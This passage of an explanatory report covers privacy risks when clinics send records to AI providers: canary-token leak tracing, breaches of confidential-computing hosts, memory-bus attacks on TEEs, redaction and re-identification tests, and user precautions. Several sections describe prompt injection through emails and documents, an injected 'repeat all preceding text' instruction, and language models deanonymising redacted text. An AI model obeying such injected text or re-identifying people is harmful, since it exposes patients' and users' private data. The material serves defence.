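The Dragos experiment found at least three break-ins, but calculating a leak rate for the whole market would also require knowing how many hosts it tested equally thoroughly. The two million prompts can't substitute for that number, because thousands of prompts to the same host are repeated tests of one company. The figures for MiniMax's systems are rates, but they apply only to test prompts sent to one lab's models.

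Dragos probably missed some leaks, because a canary token raises an alarm only if somebody uses it. A thief who copied prompts to study a competitor's plans, or to collect medical records, might never try the passwords in them. An attacker who recognised the keys as bait would not use them either.

Other companies' statements and actions support Dragos's main findings, which matters because Dragos sells security products and benefits when customers worry about attacks. OpenRouter removed providers after its own investigation, Together AI and Novita described leaks of their own, and MiniMax confirmed that its software had opened links from private requests. The marketplace and the three hosts are still unnamed, so customers can't check whether they used them unless a company notifies them.

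### Does buying directly from a large lab avoid the problem?

Buying directly from a lab removes the router, the marketplace and any reseller, which eliminates several of the leaks that Dragos found. Dragos calls this the smallest exposure available, although a lab can still be broken into or share data with other companies under an agreement. Buying directly also doesn't protect users from a lab's own mistakes, such as the one involving DeepSeek's database.

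The break-ins are weak evidence of how well the largest American labs protect their servers. None of those labs has publicly confirmed a leak, but Dragos' three hosts remain unnamed. The large labs probably have bigger security teams than a small host or a seller working from home. They are also more attractive targets, since one break-in could give an attacker the prompts of far more people.

One of Dragos' findings does apply to a large American provider, which kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has a good reason to open a link it receives, but repeated visits weeks later mean that it also stored the link, which customers might not expect.

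The clinic may be unable to choose a direct route, because its software supplier decides how to reach the model. A supplier can use a router without realising it. For example, OpenRouter announced on 16 November that it now powers inference on Hugging Face, so a developer who picks a model there may be using OpenRouter and a host behind it. Even a supplier that knows it uses a router may not know who received a particular letter, since the router can choose a different host for each request. According to Cornelißen, Dragos therefore recommends that developers select the hosts themselves and check that changing a privacy setting changes where their requests go.

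## Can hardware stop the provider from reading prompts?

Confidential computing is supposed to stop the company that runs a model from reading its customers' prompts. The server decrypts the prompt only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and makes inaccessible to the machine's owner. The hardware also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the software running there. Apple, Google and Meta use this technology for some AI features, and several small companies sell it to developers. In November 2026, two of the small companies reported break-ins, and a researcher found a flaw in a third company's encryption.

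### The letter's route through a protected server

If the clinic's assistant used a model on a protected server, the referral letter would go through six steps:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, a complete computer in software whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
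2. The software inside creates two keys. The public key can only encrypt, so anyone may have it. The private key decrypts, and it stays in the protected memory.
3. The assistant sends a random number and asks for an attestation. The processor returns a certificate that covers the measurement, the public key and the random number, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The graphics chip that runs the model supplies its own certificate.
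4. The assistant checks the signatures and the random number, then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the published source code. If anything doesn't match, it should stop.
5. The assistant uses the public key to agree on a temporary key and encrypts the letter with it. Routers and load balancers then pass on text they can't read.
6. The software in the protected area decrypts the letter, runs the model, encrypts the summary, and deletes the text and the temporary key.

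The hardware doesn't enforce the deletion of prompts. A program inside the protected area could save every prompt to a log, and the attestation would still be genuine. Customers can rely on the deletion only because somebody can read the published code and check whether it keeps anything.

Who can read the prompt also depends on which computer does the checking and encrypting. In the clinic's case, the product's server fetches the letter from the mailbox. If that server encrypts the letter for the model host, the host can't read it but the company selling the assistant can. To keep both from reading it, the clinic's computer would have to fetch and encrypt the letter. This is easier for WhatsApp, because the user's phone already holds the messages.

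### What a valid attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip recorded a specific measurement and that a specific key belongs to the measured software. The random number proves that the certificate is not a replayed copy. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) explains that a client that checks an attestation learns that one piece of software looked correct at one moment.

Remote attestation doesn't show whether the software has flaws, whether an attacker has taken it over since it started, or whether the measurement covered everything that affects it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives good evidence that measurements can be incomplete. The firm audited Meta's system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious.

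WhatsApp's system read some configuration files after the processor had taken the measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have added a setting that loaded an extra program, such as one that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have matched the published code. The measurement also left out the tables that list a computer's devices for the operating system. A forged table could have described a fake device and given it access to the protected memory.

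WhatsApp also made mistakes in checking the certificate. It accepted the firmware's own report of its security patches, so an attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could report a newer version. The attestations also contained no random number from the client, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its certificate and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received the messages of every user who connected to it.

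Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed with a written justification for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults lay in the implementation, not in the idea of a TEE, but it expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

A client may also need to check which model is answering. On 5 May 2026, a strict client detected that NEAR AI's service had substituted a Qwen model for the DeepSeek model the user had requested, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, a public register of protected AI services. Andrew Miller, who wrote the register, is one of the original contributors to dstack, the open-source software on which NEAR AI and Phala build. Such a substitution wouldn't expose the letter, but the clinic would be relying on a model it hadn't tested.

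Few customers will compare fingerprints themselves, and if the provider does it for them, they must trust the provider again. To address this, NEAR AI added Intel's Trust Authority, an outside service that checks the hardware's evidence and signs the result. This makes it harder to pass off a false certificate, but it doesn't show that the measured software is safe. Checking tools can also have faults. In May, Phala's tool read certificates from Nvidia and Intel's service without verifying the signatures, so it could have accepted forged ones. Miller's register, which used the same tool, had the same weakness.

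### Who can check the systems in use

| System | What it is for | Who can check the software |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's AI features, when the device can't handle the request | Outside researchers, using published software images and a public log |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Some Gemini features on phones | Mainly Google and the reviewers it hires |
| Meta's Private Processing | Optional AI features in WhatsApp | Trail of Bits audited it; other researchers can't yet fully reproduce the software |
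| NEAR AI and Phala | Open models for developers | Anyone with the skill, because much of the code and configuration is public |
| Venice | Private models that it resells from NEAR AI and Phala | Anyone for the protected servers, but not for Venice's own servers in between |

Apple's devices refuse to send data to a server unless the server's software appears in a public log. Apple could still publish software with a flaw, but it couldn't secretly use a different version for one user's phone without leaving evidence. Researchers still have to trust Apple about the chips, which it designs.

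Outsiders can check less of Google's design. The security company NCC Group reviewed it for Google and concluded that the design strongly limits what individual insiders can do, but that Google as an organisation could still access the data. The clinic could not simply move its assistant to any of these three systems, because each company built its system for its own features.

The two largest specialist AI labs are at an earlier stage. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a paper on using confidential inference to protect both the customer's data and the lab's model. It describes including AI chips either by building protection into the chip or by linking the chip to a protected area on an ordinary processor. OpenAI has published its own white paper, and announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private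 Inference* (Miller, 2026). Customers can't yet tell from a test which models private inference will cover or who will be able to check the software.

Hardware protection slows recent chips only slightly. Researchers at Phala tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found that protection slowed typical requests by less than 7% and barely slowed large models. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the processor and the graphics chip. Outsiders can't easily make the same comparison for Apple, Google or Meta, because those companies don't offer the same cloud features without protection.

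Checking the attestation also takes time. In the register's May results, a check appears to have taken 2 to 6 seconds for the available NEAR AI models, and 37 and 66 seconds for two models from another host. A client can check once and then send many prompts, so a busy clinic would rarely notice the delay.

Those results also show that the small services were hard to verify. Only one of the 22 entries passed every automated check, although several failed because a model was unavailable or the connection timed out. That entry was a Venice model with end-to-end encryption, and a researcher later found a serious weakness in it.

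### An intruder inside the protected area

NEAR AI's protected servers used SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Data sent to SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights can run as code, so the function is meant to have a password. According to Miller, NEAR AI never set one and relied on a proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, to keep outsiders away. The proxy had a flaw that let an outside request through. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used both weaknesses to run code inside the protected area.

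On 8 November, the attacker could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that confidential computing doesn't protect against a flaw in the software running inside it. Checking the attestation would probably not have warned the clinic, because the server had started with exactly the software that NEAR AI had published, which contained the flaw.

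The attacker used the server to get into other parts of NEAR AI's systems and took account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents that ran on an older system without a TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker opened stored conversations or file uploads in Private Chat, a product it had already retired.

Some customers may not know that their requests were at risk. NEAR AI contacted the users whose accounts or agents it had confirmed were affected, but hasn't said whether it contacted people whose requests passed through the server, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI to run the GLM 5.3 Flash model in its Leo assistant. One of the configuration files without a password was for that model, but NEAR AI hasn't said whether the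 affected server handled any of Brave's chats.

An outside company, teemoon, came close to preventing the attack. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI and had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code. A customer of an ordinary host could not have checked for a missing password. Public code made that check possible, but it also let attackers read the same files.

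### A server in developer mode

Phala sells only TEE-based inference and was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos experiment. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly. Miller also reports that the developer Steve Phillips had already found Phala's live traffic passing through software left in a similar mode.

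Miller's register had also recorded development software on Phala's servers in May. Every model checked under Phala's own label started from an image that let the operator log in from the host machine. A production image without that login existed, but Phala hadn't switched to it. Miller doesn't show that this flaw caused November's breach.

A careful reviewer could find the May login, as Miller did, because the script that installed the operator's key was part of the measured software. A client that checked only whether the certificate was genuine would have accepted the server. The clinic would then have had an apparently valid attestation for a machine that Phala's staff could enter.

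In another Phala incident in June, a flaw in the interface for managing customers' own protected machines let an attacker add a malicious script that ran at startup. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the script may have read decrypted settings, which often contain passwords. Phala's timeline puts the first confirmed change at 22:26 on 31 May. A customer reported it at 14:47 the next day, and Phala fixed the flaw an hour later. An attestation can reveal a change like this only if somebody keeps checking after the machine restarts.

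### A reply key outside the encryption

Venice offers end-to-end encryption between the user and a protected server that another company runs. The user's software encrypts the prompt with the server's public key and supplies a second public key so the server can encrypt the answer. According to Venice's documentation, users send this second key in a header, a label sent with the request but outside its encrypted part.

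Venice's servers rewrite that header on every request. Someone who controlled those servers, whether an employee or an intruder, could replace the user's key with their own. The protected server would then encrypt the answer for the attacker. At the clinic, the answer is the summary, so the attacker would learn the patient's diagnosis without decrypting the letter.

The security researcher KTibow, who reported the weakness, argued on 25 November that it also exposes the prompt. Venice or Phala could add an instruction to repeat all the preceding text, then read the conversation in the model's reply. Encrypting the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the model has to read the prompt to answer it.

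Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed the problem each time. Miller wrote one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who built a program that encrypts requests to Venice, wrote two. Juraj (2026) had still warned in August that Venice's current design did not guarantee end-to-end encryption. The usual fix is to put the reply key inside the encrypted request, where a server in the middle can't replace it unnoticed.

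Volunteers do most of the checking in this part of the industry. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these three services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, and of no bug bounty that any of them offers for it. Public code makes checking possible, but the Venice case shows that several people can read the same code and miss the same line.

### Attacks on the chips

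In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware itself. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

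The memory encryption produces the same scrambled text whenever the same data is stored at the same address. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that if the data has few possible values, an attacker can use this to build a dictionary that matches scrambled text to the original. The researchers used the leaked information to recover secret keys, including those that sign attestations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips because their protection relies on a trusted processor.

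Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack that requires physical access and control of the operating system, and then takes three minutes. The attack had no known victims when the researchers published it.

A successor called DDRop, published in September 2026, costs under $200 and can change what the processor reads. Confidential computing encrypts the server's memory but doesn't check that the memory holds the latest version of the data. DDRop's interposer blocks selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers used this on Intel's system to read a protected machine's memory and to overwrite its launch measurement, which could let a machine under the attacker's control pass as one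 running trusted software. Some results, including the memory reads, apply only to the default mode of Intel's system.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its technology is not designed to prevent physical attacks and that it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Intel also maintained that physical attacks are out of scope.

That position makes sense for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about remote attackers. It is much less reassuring if the goal is to keep the provider out, because the provider owns the building and employs the people who install the memory.

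A stolen signing key also makes the data centre's guards less useful, because an attacker can buy a server with a genuine chip, extract its key at home, and use it to sign attestations for a fake server. A client that accepts any genuine chip can't tell the fake server from a real one. Meta therefore added controls on which processors WhatsApp trusts and publishes the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes "Proof of Cloud", in which witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a known cloud operator. Both measures make a fake server harder to pass off as genuine, but neither stops an operator from tampering with its own approved machines.

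### Did the hardware fail?

At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited software inside the protected area. Phala left a bypass switched on, and Venice's reply key was outside the encryption. None of these cases shows that anyone broke the chips' protection. Miller helped write dstack and so has a stake in defending the technology, but the published accounts support the view that the faults were in configuration and software. Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion about WhatsApp.

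This distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but it does little to reassure the clinic. To use the processor's protection, the clinic must also rely on the model server, the proxy, the encryption format and the staff who configure them. A fault in any of these can expose the letter even when the chip works as designed. The physical attacks also can't be blamed on software alone, because they break the hardware's protection directly.

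Confidential computing still reduces the number of people who can read a prompt. At an ordinary host, an engineer can turn on logging, or a monitoring program can copy links out of prompts, and customers can't find out. On a properly configured protected server, either change would normally alter the measurement, and a strict client would refuse to connect. The company also has less to hand over if a court demands its records. These are advantages over a written promise, provided that the client checks the measurement and someone competent has reviewed the code behind it.

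The break-ins don't show whether protected hosts are safer than ordinary ones. According to Miller, TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, so they are overrepresented among the three hosts that OpenRouter apparently removed. But three hosts, only one of them a TEE provider, are far too small a sample for a comparison. A small host may also have weak security for reasons unrelated to its chips.

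A TEE also doesn't protect against malicious instructions in the prompt. EchoLeak would work just as well if Copilot's model ran in one, because the model would still read the attacker's email and the browser would still load the image.

### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption computes on data without decrypting it, so the customer would not have to trust the chip or the software inside it with the text. Only the customer can decrypt the result.

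In a toy example, the clinic wants a server to add 5 and 7 without revealing them. It picks two secret random numbers, 312 and 845, adds them to 5 and 7 respectively, and sends the results, 317 and 852. The server returns their sum, 1,169. The clinic subtracts the sum of its secret numbers, 1,157, and gets 12.

Real schemes can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them, and most of a language model's work consists of those two operations. But each operation adds a little random error, so the server has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping to keep the error from corrupting the result. Other operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, have to be approximated with additions and multiplications.

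All this makes homomorphic encryption extremely slow for language models. THOR, a system published in 2024, took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens, roughly one paragraph of the referral letter, with BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters. The largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters, although many use only a fraction of them for each token. Later methods are faster but still far from producing a chat reply in seconds. Homomorphic encryption is more practical for small, fixed calculations. Apple, for example, uses it to let an iPhone look up a caller's number in a company's database without revealing the number.

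## What can users do to protect data themselves?

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider compute on data it cannot read, but it is too slow for chat, so a clinic that wants to keep a fact from its AI provider has to avoid sending that fact. The clinic can remove identifying details from a referral letter before sending it, or summarise the letter with a model on its own computer. Neither method needs the provider's cooperation. Removing only the patient's name is often not enough to hide who the patient is.

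### What the letter reveals without a name

Suppose the patient has a disease that affects one person in 50,000 and lives in a city of 500,000. About ten people there have the disease, and about five of them share the patient's sex. If their births are spread evenly over eight decades, an average of 0.6 of them were born in each decade. There is a slightly better than even chance that nobody else in the city shares the patient's disease, sex and decade of birth.

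*Participation in patient support forums*, a study of rare diseases, treats a group of fewer than five people as high risk, and this patient's group is almost certainly smaller than that. A reader of the letter would still have to know who has the disease to name the patient, but relatives, colleagues or members of an online support group might know. The risk is much lower for a common condition. If one person in 12 has asthma, about 2,600 people in the city fit the description.

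Removing the city from the letter helps less than it seems to, because the AI company knows which clinic holds the account. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that deleting an employer's name from a prompt doesn't hide it from a provider that bills the employer.

### How well automatic redaction works

Older redaction tools look for fixed patterns, such as phone numbers, or use small models trained to recognise names and places, while newer ones use language models. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined all three methods on one workstation. The combination found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes and 95.3% in hospital discharge summaries.

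The summaries contained an average of 59 identifiers each, so the second figure means that the tool missed nearly three per summary, almost all of them names. It also removed a lot of harmless text. Only a little over half of the passages it removed from the nursing notes were identifiers. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

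Redaction tools also miss identifiers that only local people would recognise. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on 100 notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the identifiers, compared with 75.9% for a specialised tool from Stanford, which ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses. Sonnet often missed the abbreviation "TCH" and the names of hospital buildings. Adding such categories to the prompt reduced these misses from 61 to 13.

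The models in that test also flagged 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of them and confirmed that all 49 were real identifiers. Published success rates may therefore be too high, since they usually count only the identifiers that people found.

If a clinic sends a letter to a hosted model for redaction, that host sees the sensitive data, so this helps only if the clinic trusts it more than the host it is hiding the data from. Some redaction tools avoid this problem by running on the user's own device. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026 as a model that anyone can download. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation on 32 datasets, found that it detected email addresses most easily and people's names least easily. Rampart, built by the US government's National Design Studio, removes personal details in the browser before the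 user's message is sent. Groot and Coristine (2026), who work at the studio, describe it in *Introducing Rampart* as a first line of defence.

After software redacts a letter, a person should still read it before sending it. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared tools on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group. The best, a Microsoft service, came close to clinicians' performance, but smaller language models often removed too much or invented text. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that such errors can change clinically relevant facts.

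### Can a language model still work out who it is?

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures whether redacted text still points to one person, which counting the identifiers a tool removes doesn't show. In the benchmark, a language model guesses personal details from the redacted text. A person counts as re-identified if the model recovers a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

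After redaction, the model re-identified an average of 44% of people when the original text stated their details plainly, and 69% when it used unusual spellings or formats. The researchers chose people whose details were rare in combination, so these rates apply fairly well to the patient with the rare disease but not to patients in general.

One result suggests that redaction works much better when the user decides in advance which facts could identify a particular patient. A method that repeatedly attacked and rewrote the text cut re-identification to 2% for plainly stated details when it had an exact list of what to hide. With a general-purpose list, the rate was 56%.

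Removing names gives less protection against an attacker with web search. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves online, and left out all personal names. They then masked other names, such as places and organisations, in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. At least one of 12 model set-ups still named the right person in 85.3% of these. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

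Everyone in that test had left traces on the public web, but most patients have left none about their diagnoses. The danger is greater for a lawyer, scientist or business owner who pastes in a description of their own work, and for people who use a false name online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent identified pseudonymous users of the website Hacker News with high precision, work that would take a human investigator hours.

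*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion by using a large set of detectors together. When an attacker tried to match emails by the same person, its first choice was right for 71.98% of the original emails but only 3.94% of the redacted ones, even with training. According to Maier's (2026) blog post of the same title, the names an attacker got right in another test were names the detectors had missed. Requiring two detectors to agree before removing anything raised the number of names left in the emails from 152 to 1,816.

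That is good evidence for using several detectors and removing whatever any of them finds, but weaker evidence about the referral letter. The matching attack succeeded on only 2.73% of medical reports even before redaction, so redaction could not have lowered the rate by much. The attack also relied on comparing documents with each other, whereas a neighbour who knows one person with the disease could identify the patient from the letter alone.

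### Placeholders that the clinic's computer restores

Redaction can be reversible. A program on the administrator's computer replaces "Anna Moore" with `[PATIENT_1]` wherever the name appears and keeps a table of the replacements. The provider receives only the placeholder. When the summary comes back, the program uses the table to put the name back. If the model has changed or dropped a placeholder, *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves that item unrestored, which is safer than guessing whose name belongs there.

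The program can only replace what it detects. Agyemang and colleagues tested this on 1,300 artificial prompts. They counted a sensitive item as leaked if all of it, or a fragment of at least four characters, remained in the outgoing text:

| Content of the prompts | Pattern rules only | With a name detector | With a local model as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 81.2% leaked | 15.3% | 0.6% |
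| Passwords and keys | 52.1% | 31.8% | 6.4% |
| Descriptions that imply who someone is | 100% | 95.0% | 43.6% |
| Private source code | 90.5% | 58.5% | 31.3% |

The figures in the last column are low mainly because the local model answered many requests itself, including 94% of those with personal details, so they never left the computer. Agyemang and colleagues didn't measure how good those answers were. The figures for descriptions are probably too high, because a four-letter fragment such as "wife" counts as a leak. With the name detector, 11.4% of the descriptions got through in full.

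These measures require the clinic's administrator to work differently. A filter in the browser can't redact a letter that the assistant fetches through a connector, because the letter goes straight from the mail provider to the AI company. The administrator would have to disconnect the mailbox, open the letter, redact it and paste it into the assistant. The redacted text is still personal data under the GDPR, because the clinic keeps the table needed to reverse the redaction.

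### When the answer depends on the missing facts

A summary of the referral letter doesn't need the patient's name, but it does need the diagnosis. Each detail therefore calls for its own decision:

| Detail | What to send | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, patient number | Placeholders | The summary doesn't depend on them |
| Date of birth | Age, or decade if that is enough | Age can affect a dose |
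| Dates of visits | Intervals, such as "six weeks later" | The order of events matters |
| Diagnosis and medication | The true facts | They are what the summary is about |

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how hiding facts affects the quality of a model's answers by removing those facts from prompts and having a second model score the answers. The scores have no everyday unit, but they can be compared with each other. When people wanted a definite task done, removing information about their relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points. Removing health details made almost no difference, presumably because few of those tasks depended on them.

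Inventing health details led to scores 14.04 points lower than leaving them out for the same kind of task, because the model based its answers on the false details. A made-up kidney disease, unlike a made-up name, could change the advice about a drug.

Hiding only names has little effect on how well a model performs. Maier and colleagues found that replacing names with realistic false ones barely changed a program's ability to find medications in discharge letters, which scored 0.364 on their scale instead of 0.371. *Redakto* (2026) tested another redaction tool and also found no substantial loss in most cases. Redaction therefore suits tasks such as shortening or rewording a letter. It is less suitable for questions about a patient's rare disease, because the model needs to know the disease, which is also the most identifying fact.

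### Running a model on the clinic's own computer

A local model can process the whole letter without sending it anywhere. Free programs such as Ollama run models with published weights on ordinary computers. Running the model locally keeps the text from the inference provider, its other customers, any router and the network observer. A court can still demand the letter, but only from the clinic.

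Other risks remain:

- **The model file or its software may be malicious.** Some file formats can contain program code that runs when the user loads the model. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and their labels. It can't protect against a tampered package, such as the versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords in March 2026.
- **Prompt injection works on local models too.** If the administrator gives the model access to the mailbox and the web, a malicious email can make it send data out from the clinic's own computer.
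- **A thief can take the laptop.** The letters and chat history are then on a disk in the thief's hands, so the clinic needs full-disk encryption and a strong password.

Some programs that run models locally also offer hosted models in the same menu. Users can check which kind they are using by disconnecting the computer from the internet and asking a question.

Burkin's workstation, for example, had an Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and the language model took about 0.4 seconds to process a nursing note. The card alone cost $999 at launch in January 2025, but memory shortages since then make that a poor guide to its price in late 2026.

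Cheaper hardware limits users to smaller models, and model size affects performance even on a narrow task like redaction. In Burkin's early tests, which combined the language model with simpler detectors, the share of identifiers found rose from 88.6% with the smallest Gemma model to 93.4% and 96.8% with larger ones. Palacios and colleagues found that OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model cut notes short and did worse than the older Stanford tool.

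Models with public weights can perform nearly as well as the best hosted ones. In Wen and Li's identification test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash scored within 1.3 percentage points of the best commercial models. But such models can be far too large for a desktop computer. Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of Kimi K3, has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as Burkin's model.

How much difference a clinic would notice between a local model and a hosted one depends mostly on its hardware and the task. In Agyemang and colleagues' tests, a three-billion-parameter model classified 94% of the requests containing personal details as ones it could handle, but only 38% of those containing source code. A good local model can probably summarise a one-page letter easily, but checking a long contract or repairing a large program is much more likely to need a hosted model. The clinic can check the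 difference by comparing both models' summaries of a few invented letters.

### Keeping strangers' text away from private records

An attacker who uses prompt injection can steal only data that the assistant can reach. Users can work on untrusted documents in one session and private records in another, which breaks up the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. For example, a session that summarises web pages should not be connected to a mailbox, and one that handles patient records should not browse the web.

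A referral letter is hard to handle safely because it contains private data and comes from an outside source, so it could carry a prompt injection. Users can open a separate session for each letter, with no connectors and nothing else in the context. A genuine letter probably contains no attack, and if an attacker forged the letter, the session contains only what the attacker wrote. An injection can still make the summary false, but it can't access earlier letters.

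Memory would undermine this separation, so for sensitive work the administrator should turn off both saved memories and the use of past chats, or use a temporary chat. Pasting an answer from the untrusted session into the private one also carries over any injection hidden in the answer.

Users can protect their data by turning connectors on only while a task needs them. If a mailbox is connected for ten minutes instead of all year, the AI system will encounter far fewer malicious pages while it has access to the email.

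### Keeping passwords and keys out

Users can protect a password more easily than a diagnosis because the model can almost always help without the password. A developer who wants help with a database connection can write `DATABASE_PASSWORD` in place of the real password and fill it in later. With a coding agent, keeping secrets from the model means moving them out of the project's folder.

Scanning software can catch some mistakes before a prompt leaves the computer. Agyemang and colleagues' pattern rules caught every AWS access key, which has a recognisable form, but missed ordinary passwords, which can look like any other text. A scanner is therefore a useful backup, but it does not make it safe to paste configuration files without checking them.

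Anyone who has pasted a live key into a chat should replace it, then cancel the old one. Deleting the chat isn't enough, and speed matters. McDaniel, whose employer sells software that blocks secrets in prompts, says Microsoft observed an AI agent go from searching GitHub to copying data out of a company's store of secrets in about five minutes.

### Planting canary tokens

Users can set the kind of trap that Dragos used to trace leaks. The clinic could put an email about an invented patient in its mailbox and include in it a web link or an AWS key that appears nowhere else. Free services generate these links and keys and send an alert when someone uses one. Any AWS key should belong to an empty account, and the clinic should keep a list, stored outside the mailbox, of where it put each link or key.

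As with Dragos' keys, any use of the clinic's key almost certainly means text from that email leaked, but it doesn't show who leaked it. A visit to a link is weaker evidence because many visits are automatic. Testing a link for a few days in normal use shows which visits are routine.

The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no one is copying the clinic's mail. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is copying it, and that a thief would try the key 30% of the time. If no alarm comes, the chance that someone is copying the mail falls only to about 7% (0.07 ÷ 0.97).

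### Rules for a workplace

These precautions fail if staff use a different product from the one the clinic has secured. In 2023, Samsung employees put confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools on its devices. A ban is hard to enforce because an administrator in a hurry can use a personal phone. Offering an approved assistant that does the job well removes much of the reason to use other tools, and the clinic can then focus on checking one product's settings and contract.

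Official advice to individual users is short. In 2023, the UK's NCSC advised people not to enter sensitive information into public chatbots or ask them anything that would cause problems if made public. Guidance from US agencies is mostly for organisations that build or run AI systems. In 2025, the cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommended encryption, access controls and digital signatures for AI data. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists data privacy among 12 risks to manage.

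None of this covers what an administrator should do with Thursday's letter, so the clinic has to write that rule itself. The rule could fit on one page, listing which assistant and account to use, which details to remove, which connectors to leave off, and whom to tell after pasting the wrong thing. Staff should be able to report a mistake without fear of punishment, because the clinic can cancel a leaked password only if somebody admits to pasting it.
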